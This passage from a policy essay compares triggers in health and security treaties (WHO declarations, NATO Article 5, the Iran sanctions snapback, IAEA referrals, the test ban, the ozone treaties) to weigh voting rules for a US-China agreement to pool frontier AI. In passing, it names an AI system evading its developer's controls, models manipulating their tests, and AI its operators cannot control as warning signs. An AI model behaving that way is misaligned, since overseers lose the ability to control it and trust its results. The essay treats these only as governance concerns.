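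The Regulations are better designed at the reporting stage. A state must report an event that meets any two of four simple criteria, long before anyone has to decide whether it is an emergency. The United States and China could write a similar test for AI incidents, with criteria such as whether a system evaded its developer's controls or acted on computers outside the company. Each government could then report incidents to the other without either having to admit there was a crisis.

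### An alarm without money or duties

Three days after the declaration in May, WHO had approved $3.9 million from its emergency fund for the outbreak, according to WHO (2026). Others also gave money, but the Regulations did not set how much they owed or when. The amendments create a new financing mechanism and direct WHO to remove barriers to the supply of vaccines and other health products. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024) notes that WHO's authority to act effectively in those areas is limited.

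A declaration can still help. In September 2014, weeks after WHO declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an emergency, the United Nations set up a special Ebola mission and the United States sent troops to build treatment centres. By then the epidemic itself was frightening governments, so it is hard to tell how much the declaration contributed. The aftermath of the January 2020 declaration suggests that a declaration has little effect when governments are not yet frightened.

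In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds designed to release money automatically during an epidemic. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose part of their capital and the money would go to poor countries. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 20 deaths in a second country. The Congolese outbreak of 2018–20 killed more than 2,200 people but very few outside Congo, so the bonds paid nothing. They did pay out about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in April 2020. How well an automatic payment works therefore depends on its threshold, and investors who stand to lose money have a reason to insist on a strict one.

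#### The Pandemic Agreement

States are now trying to attach duties to the new top level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. Under the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing during such an emergency, at least half of it as a donation. In return, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Members must adopt an annex containing the details before the agreement can open for signature. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

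WHO members had planned to finish the annex by May 2026, but on 22 May, five days after the Ebola declaration, they extended the deadline by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival designs, one from African countries and one from the European Union. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on where to keep samples and data, on what conditions to share them, and when a user's obligations begin. States also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms that WHO would later negotiate with each manufacturer. The September talks ended without consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, the target was still May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

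States agreed on the definition of a pandemic emergency in 2024 but may need three more years to agree on what they must provide when one is declared. A pooling treaty would probably face the same difficulty, since it would require states to give up far more than a share of vaccine production. However, it might need fewer parties. WHO negotiations involve more than 190 members, while a useful AI agreement could begin with the few countries that have frontier developers or make advanced chips.

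The weak consequences of a declaration also help explain why WHO can act so fast. States let one official overrule the experts, or decide before they have met, because the decision commits them to little. They would hardly let an official order the United States and China to merge their laboratories on evidence as limited as ten confirmed cases. An AI agency could have the same freedom to raise an alarm and start an investigation, but states would want much more control over any decision to pool development.

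### Where outbreaks and AI differ

An emergency declaration hurts the affected country's tourism and trade, but its government still wants the disease to end, and no owner profits from a pathogen's spread. AI developers and their governments earn money and influence from the same systems that may be dangerous, so they have a reason to resist both a finding of danger and the remedy. If WHO hesitated for months over Ebola out of concern for the economies of three small countries, an AI agency would face far more pressure from the United States or China.

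Outbreaks are also easier to confirm than worrying AI test results. In May 2026 the first samples tested negative, but a second laboratory corrected the mistake within days. Researchers elsewhere can sequence a virus from any infected traveller. Only the developer has an unreleased AI model, so an outside team needs its permission to repeat a worrying test. Confirmation may take a week for a virus, but a committee that waits for it before acting on an unreleased model might never get it.

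This exclusivity could, however, make bargaining easier. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that countries gain little reliable leverage by making access to pathogens conditional on a share of the vaccines, because manufacturers can get the same pathogens elsewhere. He would impose the sharing obligation when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product, because governments control that step. Developers of frontier AI cannot easily replace advanced chips or the largest markets. States that control either could make access to it conditional on admitting inspectors, and could do so before any alarm.

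Finally, WHO has had many chances to learn. Stocking's panel reviewed the delay in 2014, and the Independent Panel reviewed the one in 2020, before Tedros acted within three days in 2026. WHO could learn from these mistakes because each outbreak eventually ended, and a false alarm wasted money but did not make states give up control of a technology. States may get only one decision about pooling, so they would have to practise on smaller ones, such as when to report an incident or send investigators.

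## Automatic and discretionary triggers in security treaties

Security treaties can commit governments to war, sanctions or limits on weapons, which is far more than a health emergency requires. Governments have therefore fought harder over who decides whether the trigger condition has been met and who may block the response. The United States and China would have the same argument over a pooling treaty, since each would have to decide how far to accept a finding it disagreed with.

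### NATO's Article 5

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the allies regard "an armed attack against one or more of them" in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each ally must then assist the victim, but need only take "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". One ally could meet this obligation by sending an armoured division and another by sending a field hospital.

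CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression* describes three steps: an attack must occur, the allies must agree that it was an attack, and each ally then chooses its response. Because NATO works by consensus, a single ally can hold up the second step, though it can't stop the others from helping on their own.

The allies first invoked Article 5 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They agreed the next day that it would apply if the attacks had come from abroad, and confirmed this on 2 October, after American officials briefed them on the evidence. NATO radar aircraft then patrolled American airspace, but the United States began its war in Afghanistan with partners it chose itself.

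In the Brussels Treaty of 1948, Britain, France and the Low Countries promised to give any member under attack "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". The North Atlantic Treaty made a weaker promise because the US Senate would not accept wording that might take the country to war without a vote of Congress. It let each government decide how to respond.

States could fairly easily agree to a clause like this for AI, but it suits defence better than pooling. An attacker may be deterred if it expects enough allies to respond, whichever they are. But a joint project needs particular chips, staff and model weights, and would fail if the country that had them chose to send something else.

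### Sanctions that return by default

The nuclear deal of 2015 lifted UN sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear programme and closer monitoring. If Iran later cheated, Russia or China could have vetoed any resolution to bring the sanctions back. Security Council Resolution 2231 got round this by changing what the Council would vote on:

1. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance of commitments".
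2. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution "to continue in effect the terminations", which meant keeping the sanctions lifted.
3. If it passed none, the old sanctions would return after the thirtieth day and apply "in the same manner as they applied before".

Diplomats called this procedure the snapback. Sievers and Daws (2015) point out in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* that it let one permanent member bring the sanctions back, when ordinarily all five would have had to agree.

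Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese attempt to extend the relief failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The 30 days also left some time to bargain. Britain offered to extend the relief if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but in Britain's view Iran did not do so.

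#### The dispute over validity

Britain argued that the resolution required only a participant's notification. Russia called the three European countries "chronic violators" of the resolution and denied that they had any legal or procedural grounds to use it. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Russia and China have since maintained that no snapback took place, so all the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as restored, as the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports.

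A similar dispute arose in August 2020, when the United States gave notice even though it had left the nuclear deal in 2018. It claimed that it was still a "participant" for the purposes of the resolution. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members rejected the claim, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. In both attempts to use the snapback, governments argued as much about who was entitled to start it as about what Iran had done.

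#### What happened to enforcement

Just before the sanctions returned, the Iran analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate a panel of experts to monitor enforcement. So far they have failed. The sanctions committee approves its reports by consensus, and in April 2026 China and Russia rejected the candidates for its panel and opposed an update of the sanctions list. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in September eleven Security Council members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the US proposal. The sanctions still freeze Iranian assets and bar arms sales, at least for governments that accept them.

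The resolution had reversed the veto for only one decision. Every later step needed the usual agreement, and the countries that had lost the first vote could block it.

The World Trade Organization has had a similar problem. Its members automatically adopt a ruling in a trade dispute unless all of them, including the winner, oppose it. The United States could not veto rulings it disliked, so it blocked the appointment of appeal judges. Since December 2019, the appeal body has had too few judges to hear a case. The parties to an AI treaty with an automatic trigger would need to appoint staff and secure their funding before anyone could set off the trigger.

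### Nuclear inspectors and the Security Council

The IAEA separates the technical finding from the political decision. Under Article XII of its Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who passes the report to the agency's board of 35 governments. If the board agrees that a country has broken its obligations, it "shall report the non-compliance to all members and to the Security Council". The Council then decides what to do, and any permanent member can veto action.

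The IAEA statute sets no deadline for the report that the board "shall" make to the UN Security Council, so the trigger is not fully automatic. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The board put off the report, which required a second resolution. That resolution passed almost 15 months later, on 9 September 2026, with 23 votes in favour, three against and eight abstentions (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

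By then, Israel had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, starting the day after the finding, and the United States had joined in. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and not accounted for its enriched uranium. Before the attacks, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

Russia, China and Iran said in a joint statement that the referral "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met on the subject in October, but Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026). Murphy and the Arms Control Association both thought Council action unlikely because of the vetoes.

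The same procedure had led to sanctions twenty years earlier. Russia and China voted for the board's referral of Iran in 2006, and the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, then imposed sanctions when it refused. The board reported North Korea in April 1993, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after the country had tested a nuclear weapon. Relations among the permanent members seem to have mattered more than the strength of the inspectors' evidence.

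Keeping the two stages apart still gives governments less reason to pressure the inspectors than if the inspectors' report imposed sanctions by itself. Governments disagree bitterly about the remedy in Iran's case, but the inspectors' figures remain the standard estimate of its uranium. The separation is incomplete, though, because the formal finding is made by a vote of the governments on the board.

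### A treaty that any of 44 states can block

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect 180 days after ratification "by all States listed in Annex 2", with no judgment about danger required. Annex 2 names 44 countries that had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Nine of them have not ratified the treaty, according to *History of the Treaty*, a page by the UN's disarmament office: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

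Several of the countries that have not ratified have reasons to wait. Egypt ties the treaty's entry into force to disarmament by the nuclear powers and to wider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel has never joined, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation once predicted that China would probably ratify if the United States did. India opposed the treaty, even though its ratification is required for entry into force. In 1996 it objected to the entry-into-force rule itself, which it considered unprecedented and contrary to customary international law.

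A treaty that must be ratified by a long list of countries can easily fail to take effect, even when none of them is hostile to it. If each of 44 countries independently had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify would be only about 10 percent.

The IAEA's founders chose a better rule, under which their statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. No single government could block it, although an agency without the United States or the Soviet Union would have been much less useful. If each of the five had an independent 80 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that at least three would ratify was 94 percent, compared with 33 percent for all five. The statute took effect nine months after it opened for signature.

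The test ban has had some success even though it has not taken effect. Its signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996, and the commission's monitoring stations have detected North Korea's tests. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since then. The treaty's on-site inspections, though, cannot begin until it takes effect. States could similarly build much of the monitoring for an AI treaty before the last ratification.

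### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | Speed | Who can block it | Room to correct an error | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's Article 5 | Three weeks to a confirmed finding in 2001 | Any ally can block the common finding, but not help from individual allies | Large, because each ally can hold back | Small, because nobody can commit another country's forces |
| Snapback of sanctions on Iran | 30 days | No single country, once a participant has given valid notice | Small after 30 days, because any permanent member can veto lifting the sanctions again | Large, because one participant can start it without an independent finding |
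| IAEA referral | 15 months from finding to referral in 2025–26 | A board majority can delay it, and a permanent member can veto Council action | Large, because governments review the finding twice | Moderate, because governments vote on the finding |
| Entry into force of the test ban | Still waiting after 30 years | Any of 44 countries | Large, because a hasty start is almost impossible | Large, because a holdout can demand concessions |

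The two Iranian cases are the most useful comparison because they involve the same country and a similarly divided Council. In 2025 sanctions were set to return unless the Council acted, so its disagreement brought them back. By 2026 the default had gone back to inaction, and disagreement left the IAEA's referral without effect. When states expect deadlock, the default outcome may therefore matter more than who has a vote.

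The difference in speed would matter for AI too. In Gan's scenario, a 15-month delay between finding and referral would leave the Council only three of the 18 months to discuss a remedy. A 30-day default would leave 17 months, but only if the evidence was ready at the start.

### Why governments resist automatic triggers

A government that accepts an automatic trigger commits itself before it knows the circumstances. The senators of 1949 could not know which ally an enemy might attack, or whether that ally would have provoked the attack, so they wanted Congress to be free to decide at the time. The uncertainty is greater with AI, because a treaty signed in 2027 might be triggered in 2029 by a kind of system that nobody had imagined at the signing.

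Governments also worry that others will turn the procedure against them. John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, warned in 2015 that the snapback "creates a harmful precedent" for defeating the American veto. Sievers and Daws reply that all five permanent members had to accept the snapback, and that any of them could refuse the next one. They are right about the law, but their answer would not reassure a government deciding whether to sign an AI treaty, because signing would use up its chance to refuse.

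Precise thresholds may also be easier to evade. A country that knows exactly what counts as an armed attack can stay just below that level, and an AI developer could do the same with a limit on computing power.

The strongest argument for an automatic trigger is that governments will be tempted to explain away the evidence when the time comes to act. Governments that depend on others usually find this argument more persuasive. In 1949 the European allies wanted a firmer guarantee because they doubted that America would come to their aid, while the Americans wanted to remain free to decide. In AI, countries behind the frontier would probably ask for an automatic trigger, and the leader would probably resist it.

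Governments accept automatic triggers when they have less to lose. Russia and China agreed to the snapback in 2015, but the sanctions would fall on Iran rather than on them. Members of the World Trade Organization accepted automatic rulings because losing a trade case rarely threatens a country's survival. A pooling treaty would require the leading country to hand over what may be its most valuable technology, and neither precedent is evidence that a great power would do so against its will.

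### Three voting rules for an AI trigger

A hypothetical treaty has nine members: the United States, China and seven other countries, some of which make chips or chipmaking equipment. An American company is ahead in frontier AI development. The treaty's expert panel estimates a 25 percent probability of a danger that pooling would reduce, the same figure as after the single alarm in the earlier example. The U.S. government rejects the finding, arguing that the panel used the wrong baseline.

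Suppose that all nine governments share the values of the cautious party in that example, which counted a needless merger as 1 unit of harm and a missed danger as 9. Each would then pool above 10 percent if it had nothing else to gain or lose. But pooling would also end the American lead, whether or not the danger was real. If L is what a government loses in this way, pooling is better for it only when:

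p > (C_early + L) / (C_early + C_late)

If the United States loses 3 units when its lead ends, its cut-off rises to 40 percent. If China gains 1 unit from the end of the American lead, China's cut-off falls to zero, so it would favour pooling without any evidence. The seven other countries would gain a share in the leading systems, and if that share is worth half a unit to each, their cut-off is 5 percent. The United States might therefore reject the panel's conclusion even if it privately accepted the 25 percent figure.

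| Rule | Probability at which the treaty takes effect | Result at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China must both agree | Above 40% | Nothing happens |
| Five of the nine members must agree | Above 5% | The members must pool |
| Pooling follows unless the United States and China both object | Any, once the panel reports a danger | The members must pool |

None of these rules is triggered at 10 percent, the level all nine governments would choose if they had no stake in who was ahead.

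#### Both must agree

The American denial blocks the merger. If the danger is real, the result is a miss, and Washington risks little by denying it because most of the evidence is inside an American company. Washington could also trade its consent for something unrelated, much as Egypt does with the test ban. But under this rule neither power can force the other into a merger on weak evidence, so it is probably the only one of the three that both would sign for a full merger.

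#### A majority decides

The United States loses the vote eight to one, but the other eight countries do not get its chips. Governments can impose sanctions on Iran without its cooperation, but they cannot set up a joint project without the country that has most of the world's AI computing capacity. The other eight could stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to American companies, but that would damage their own industries as well.

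The United States would probably respond as Russia and China did after the snapback, by disputing the vote and refusing to take part in what followed. It might also leave the treaty. A majority rule is more practical for actions that the majority can carry out alone.

#### Action follows unless both object

China does not object, so the American objection has no legal effect. Some UN sanctions committees have used a broader version of this rule, which Sievers and Daws call "negative consensus", to avoid paralysis. The rule is fast and gives neither power a veto. But with a cut-off of zero, China would let every finding stand, however weak. The panel would be the only protection against a false alarm, and the two governments would fight over who sat on it.

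In a closer race, where the case for pooling is strongest, the same rule can produce a miss. Suppose each government expects to win and would count losing that prospect as 3 units. Each then has a cut-off of 40 percent, so both object at 25 percent, and the seven other countries have no say.

Barring a party from voting on its own case is a common remedy, but it would not solve this problem. With only two rivals, excluding the country under suspicion would let the other decide alone.

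#### Different rules for different actions

A treaty could reduce L by compensating the leader, such as by giving it a larger share of the project, as MacAskill's draft does. It could also apply a different rule to each action. The leader loses much less from an inspection than from a merger, so the governments' cut-offs for an inspection should be closer together. The members could agree that inspectors go in after a finding by the panel unless the United States and China both object, while a merger still needs the consent of both.

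In the example, inspectors would enter the American company despite Washington's denial and run a second, independent test. If that test also indicated danger, the probability of danger would rise from 25 to 84 percent, more than twice the American cut-off. If it did not, the probability would fall to about 6 percent, too low to justify pooling for a government with no stake in the race. Either result would give Washington a better reason for its answer than an argument about baselines.

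No voting rule can stop the American government from turning the inspectors away, as Iran has done at its bombed sites. A refusal would be some evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than a second alarm, because a government might also refuse in order to protect its companies' trade secrets.

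## Winning agreement before the risks are agreed

Voting rules matter only if governments sign the treaty that contains them. The United States and China disagree about how serious the danger from AI is, and President Trump also cites the American lead as a reason to refuse. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on 26 September 2026, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also compared fears about AI to hoaxes. The following week, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had not changed his mind, despite progress at his summit with Xi and the accord that six companies had signed.

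Better evidence could change Trump's view of the danger, but it would not make the American lead less valuable to him. Anyone who wants an early commitment to pooling must address both objections.

### Where the parties stand

#### American opponents of binding limits

David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he warned in June that the United States leads by only six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation. When Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September, he told them to go ahead without government help, and to stop asking for a government approval process or an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow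 down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

Product liability makes a company pay after its product causes harm. That is a weak deterrent to a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Sacks's advice also doesn't address the companies' main complaint, that each would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

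The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks with China but opposes binding limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before the Beijing summit in May 2026, cites two earlier treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the other signatories were left with fleets planned around limits their rival no longer observed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects both problems with AI, which has nothing like naval tonnage for inspectors to measure.

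Inspectors can hardly tell AI research apart from ordinary work, but they can count chips. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure is a better argument against unverified treaties than against treaties in general. Pooling would also avoid part of the naval problem, since the members of a joint project would keep building the newest systems together. But a secret programme like the Soviet biological weapons programme would threaten a joint project as much as it would threaten any other agreement.

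#### Parallel work or a pact without trust

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks a strong, binding agreement is probably impossible for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two would share some methods of testing for dangerous capabilities. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Officials could also judge from technical discussions whether the other side had thought seriously about a risk, without having to trust its promises.

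Sheehan concedes that this may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly, but he doesn't specify what would show that they needed to. Two governments could work in parallel now and agree on which findings would make them reconsider a pact.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, does list such findings. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries need to agree only on which catastrophes to avoid, and can go on disagreeing about privacy, censorship and military AI. Instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit, they would negotiate when to brake. Her warning signs include:

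- rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp movement toward dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development methods that leave people less able to see what AI systems are doing

If these signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching that capability. Wagman accepts that nobody can verify compliance perfectly. She wants cheating to carry a high enough chance of being caught, and serious enough consequences, that compliance is in each country's interest.

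Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. The task force has no founding treaty, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with those countries. This pressure works best on small economies, and it's hard to see who could apply it to the United States or China. Her proposal is more modest than pooling, because each country would keep its own chips and model weights.

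The major powers may be closer to agreeing on which catastrophes to avoid than the rhetoric suggests. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds them converging on four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. The article calls the fourth the most debated, which is a problem for advocates of pooling because that danger is central to their case.

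#### Chinese views

Chinese officials favour international governance of AI but distrust American reasons for wanting it. In June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries" and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026). In July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that he wanted a "symphony of global cooperation" (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026).

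Beijing's tone was harsher in September, after Amodei called for a slowdown while urging Washington to keep advanced chips from China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry criticizing "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook". But a day after the ministry's remarks, Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI.

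These statements suggest which designs Beijing would dislike, though none of them is about a joint project. MacAskill's draft would give the United States 52 percent of the project and let China buy in later. A treaty that required China to admit inspectors but left the chip restrictions in place would probably draw the same complaint as Amodei's plan.

### Public opinion and the antitrust suit

American voters are more worried about AI than their president is. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, reports that 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned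 that future AI could threaten human survival.

These answers are evidence of worry but not of support for a treaty. People who think AI is moving too fast may want a national regulator, or just fewer data centres. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) describes an election-year backlash against data centres over farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. Voters who want a slowdown might oppose pooling if they saw it as giving American technology to China.

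Companies face legal risks if they act together without the government. The four named plaintiffs in the September antitrust suit pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. On the day Amodei published his essay on slowing down, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs call this an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly, which they say would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to one company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

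Public praise for an essay seems weak evidence of an illegal agreement, so the suit may well fail. But plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if companies merged their laboratories voluntarily, or if OpenAI kept its old promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead. Companies would therefore want legal protection before they pooled anything. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, has said "there is no world" in which he would grant them an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

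Congress could solve the problem by authorising the merger in the law implementing a pooling treaty. But a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators could block it if all 100 were present.

### A promise that applies only if the danger appears

Governments that disagree about the danger could still agree on what to do if it appears. Suppose a sceptical government would lose 100 units from pooling and sees a 2 percent chance that the trigger will be met in the next five years. Signing then gives it an expected loss of only 2 units. A second government puts the chance at 30 percent and expects pooling to save it 900 units, so the sceptic's promise to pool is worth up to 270 units to it. Because they disagree about the odds, the second government could give the sceptic 20 units in money or trade concessions and both would expect to gain.

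The price of 2 holds only if the trigger is never met by mistake, costs nothing to run and has an honest judge. Suppose instead that evaluators run a test every quarter and that, like the single alarm in the earlier example, it gives a false alarm in 5 percent of quarters without danger. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 64 percent, and the sceptic's price rises to about 65. A repeated test with a modest error rate is therefore almost useless for persuading sceptics. If the treaty requires two independent alarms in the same quarter, the chance of a false trigger over five years falls to about 5 percent and the price to about 7.

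Monitoring burdens the sceptic even if nothing happens, partly because inspectors may learn trade secrets. The sceptic may also distrust whoever judges whether the trigger has been met. Sacks has already questioned METR's independence, and an international panel with Chinese members would meet more suspicion in Washington.

| What the sceptic takes into account | Chance that the trigger is met in five years | Expected cost of signing |
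|---|---|---|
| Real danger only | 2% | 2 |
| Also false alarms, with two independent alarms required | 7% | 7 |
| Also monitoring, at half a unit a year | 7% | 9 |
| Also a 10 percent chance that a biased panel declares a danger regardless | 16% | 19 |

A payment of 20 units would barely cover the final price. Most of the increase comes from false alarms and distrust, so a worried government might gain more by spending on better tests and a more credible panel than on larger payments.

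A more serious objection is that the sceptic may not keep the promise. Once the trigger is met, pooling means losing 100 units rather than 2. If the evidence has convinced the sceptic by then, it would probably pool anyway. If not, it must accept that loss because of a danger it considers imaginary, and it will look for a way out. The promise makes the most difference to a government that the evidence has half convinced, because the penalty for breaking its word could be enough to make it pool.

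Governments could make that penalty real by putting something at stake in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes several ways to discourage countries from leaving a treaty, and these could also serve this purpose. For example, each side could have switches that permanently shut off the other's chips, or both could move important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them. But a sceptical government would see the risk that these powers might be misused as another reason not to sign. It could also make signing less burdensome for itself by insisting on a threshold so strict that the trigger would almost never be met, but its promise would then be of little use to anyone else.

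### Commitment before anyone knows who will lead

A country that expects to win a race has little reason to share the prize, but one that isn't sure of winning may prefer a guaranteed share. Suppose leading alone is worth 100 units to a country, falling behind is worth minus 50, and a place in a joint project is worth 55. With an even chance of leading, the country expects 25 units from the race, so it should join the project. It should refuse only if it puts its chance of leading above 70 percent. The more a country fears domination by the winner, the higher this threshold is.

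Space law offers an encouraging precedent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred countries from claiming territory on the Moon two and a half years before anyone landed there. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union were both trying to get there first, and neither could be sure it would succeed.

Deep-seabed mining is a closer precedent for pooling. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea provided for an international mining body called the Enterprise, and private miners could be required to sell it their technology. Nobody was yet mining the seabed commercially, but the United States expected its companies to be among the first and refused to sign. In 1994 governments dropped that requirement to win over the industrial countries, but the United States still has not joined. Uncertainty about who will lead is therefore not enough to secure agreement if one country already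 expects to be ahead.

Trump clearly thinks he knows who will lead in AI. Rivals can also be too optimistic about their own chances. If the United States and China each put their chance of leading at 75 percent, both will refuse to join a pooled project, even though at least one estimate must be too high.

Governments may be less certain who will lead at later stages of AI. A country that leads today could lose its advantage to theft or to a training method that needs fewer chips. Governments might therefore find it easier to make a commitment that covers only AI able to replace human researchers, not today's products. They would have to make it soon, because the leader will become surer of its position as that stage approaches.

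### A framework first and duties later

In the 1980s, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before they agreed on how much danger it was in. They first signed a treaty that required little more than research, and later added limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam.

| Date | What scientists knew | What governments did |
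|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs could destroy ozone, but nobody had observed a loss | No international agreement |
| March 1985 | The evidence still came mainly from models, and the latest American estimate of the eventual loss was only 2 to 4 percent | Signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research and exchange of data but set no limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent | Later resumed talks on limits |
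| September 1987 | The loss was undeniable, but scientists still disagreed about its cause | Adopted the Montreal Protocol, to freeze the use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1999 |
| March 1988 | An international panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause | Continued ratifying the protocol, which took effect in January 1989 |
| June 1990 | Scientists had also found losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere | Agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000 |

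The estimate in the second row was unusually low. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences had expected an eventual ozone loss of about 16 percent, so governments signed the Vienna Convention when the danger appeared to be shrinking. Sceptics could accept the convention because it committed them to almost nothing. But it gave negotiators a forum and a procedure for adding protocols, and governments asked them to keep working toward limits. Negotiators could build on this groundwork when the Antarctic measurements appeared two months after the signing.

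The Montreal Protocol also had two useful rules. It took effect after 11 ratifications by countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no small country could block it. A two-thirds vote of its members could later tighten the limits on chemicals already listed and bind everyone, provided the majority represented at least half of consumption. An AI treaty could weight votes by computing power in the same way, but the United States has so much of the world's capacity that it would have a veto under either rule.

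In the ozone talks, duties grew with the evidence partly because those who had to give up CFCs could bear the loss. No country's security depended on CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes. American producers began to support international limits in 1986, partly because they feared strict national rules that their foreign competitors would escape. In September 2026, AI companies had a similar motive for supporting common limits, but there is no substitute for frontier AI that they could sell.

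The 1992 climate treaty used the same method with less success. Five years later in Kyoto, governments agreed on binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified the agreement and global emissions continued to rise. A framework treaty makes later commitments easier to negotiate, but it doesn't give governments a reason to accept them.

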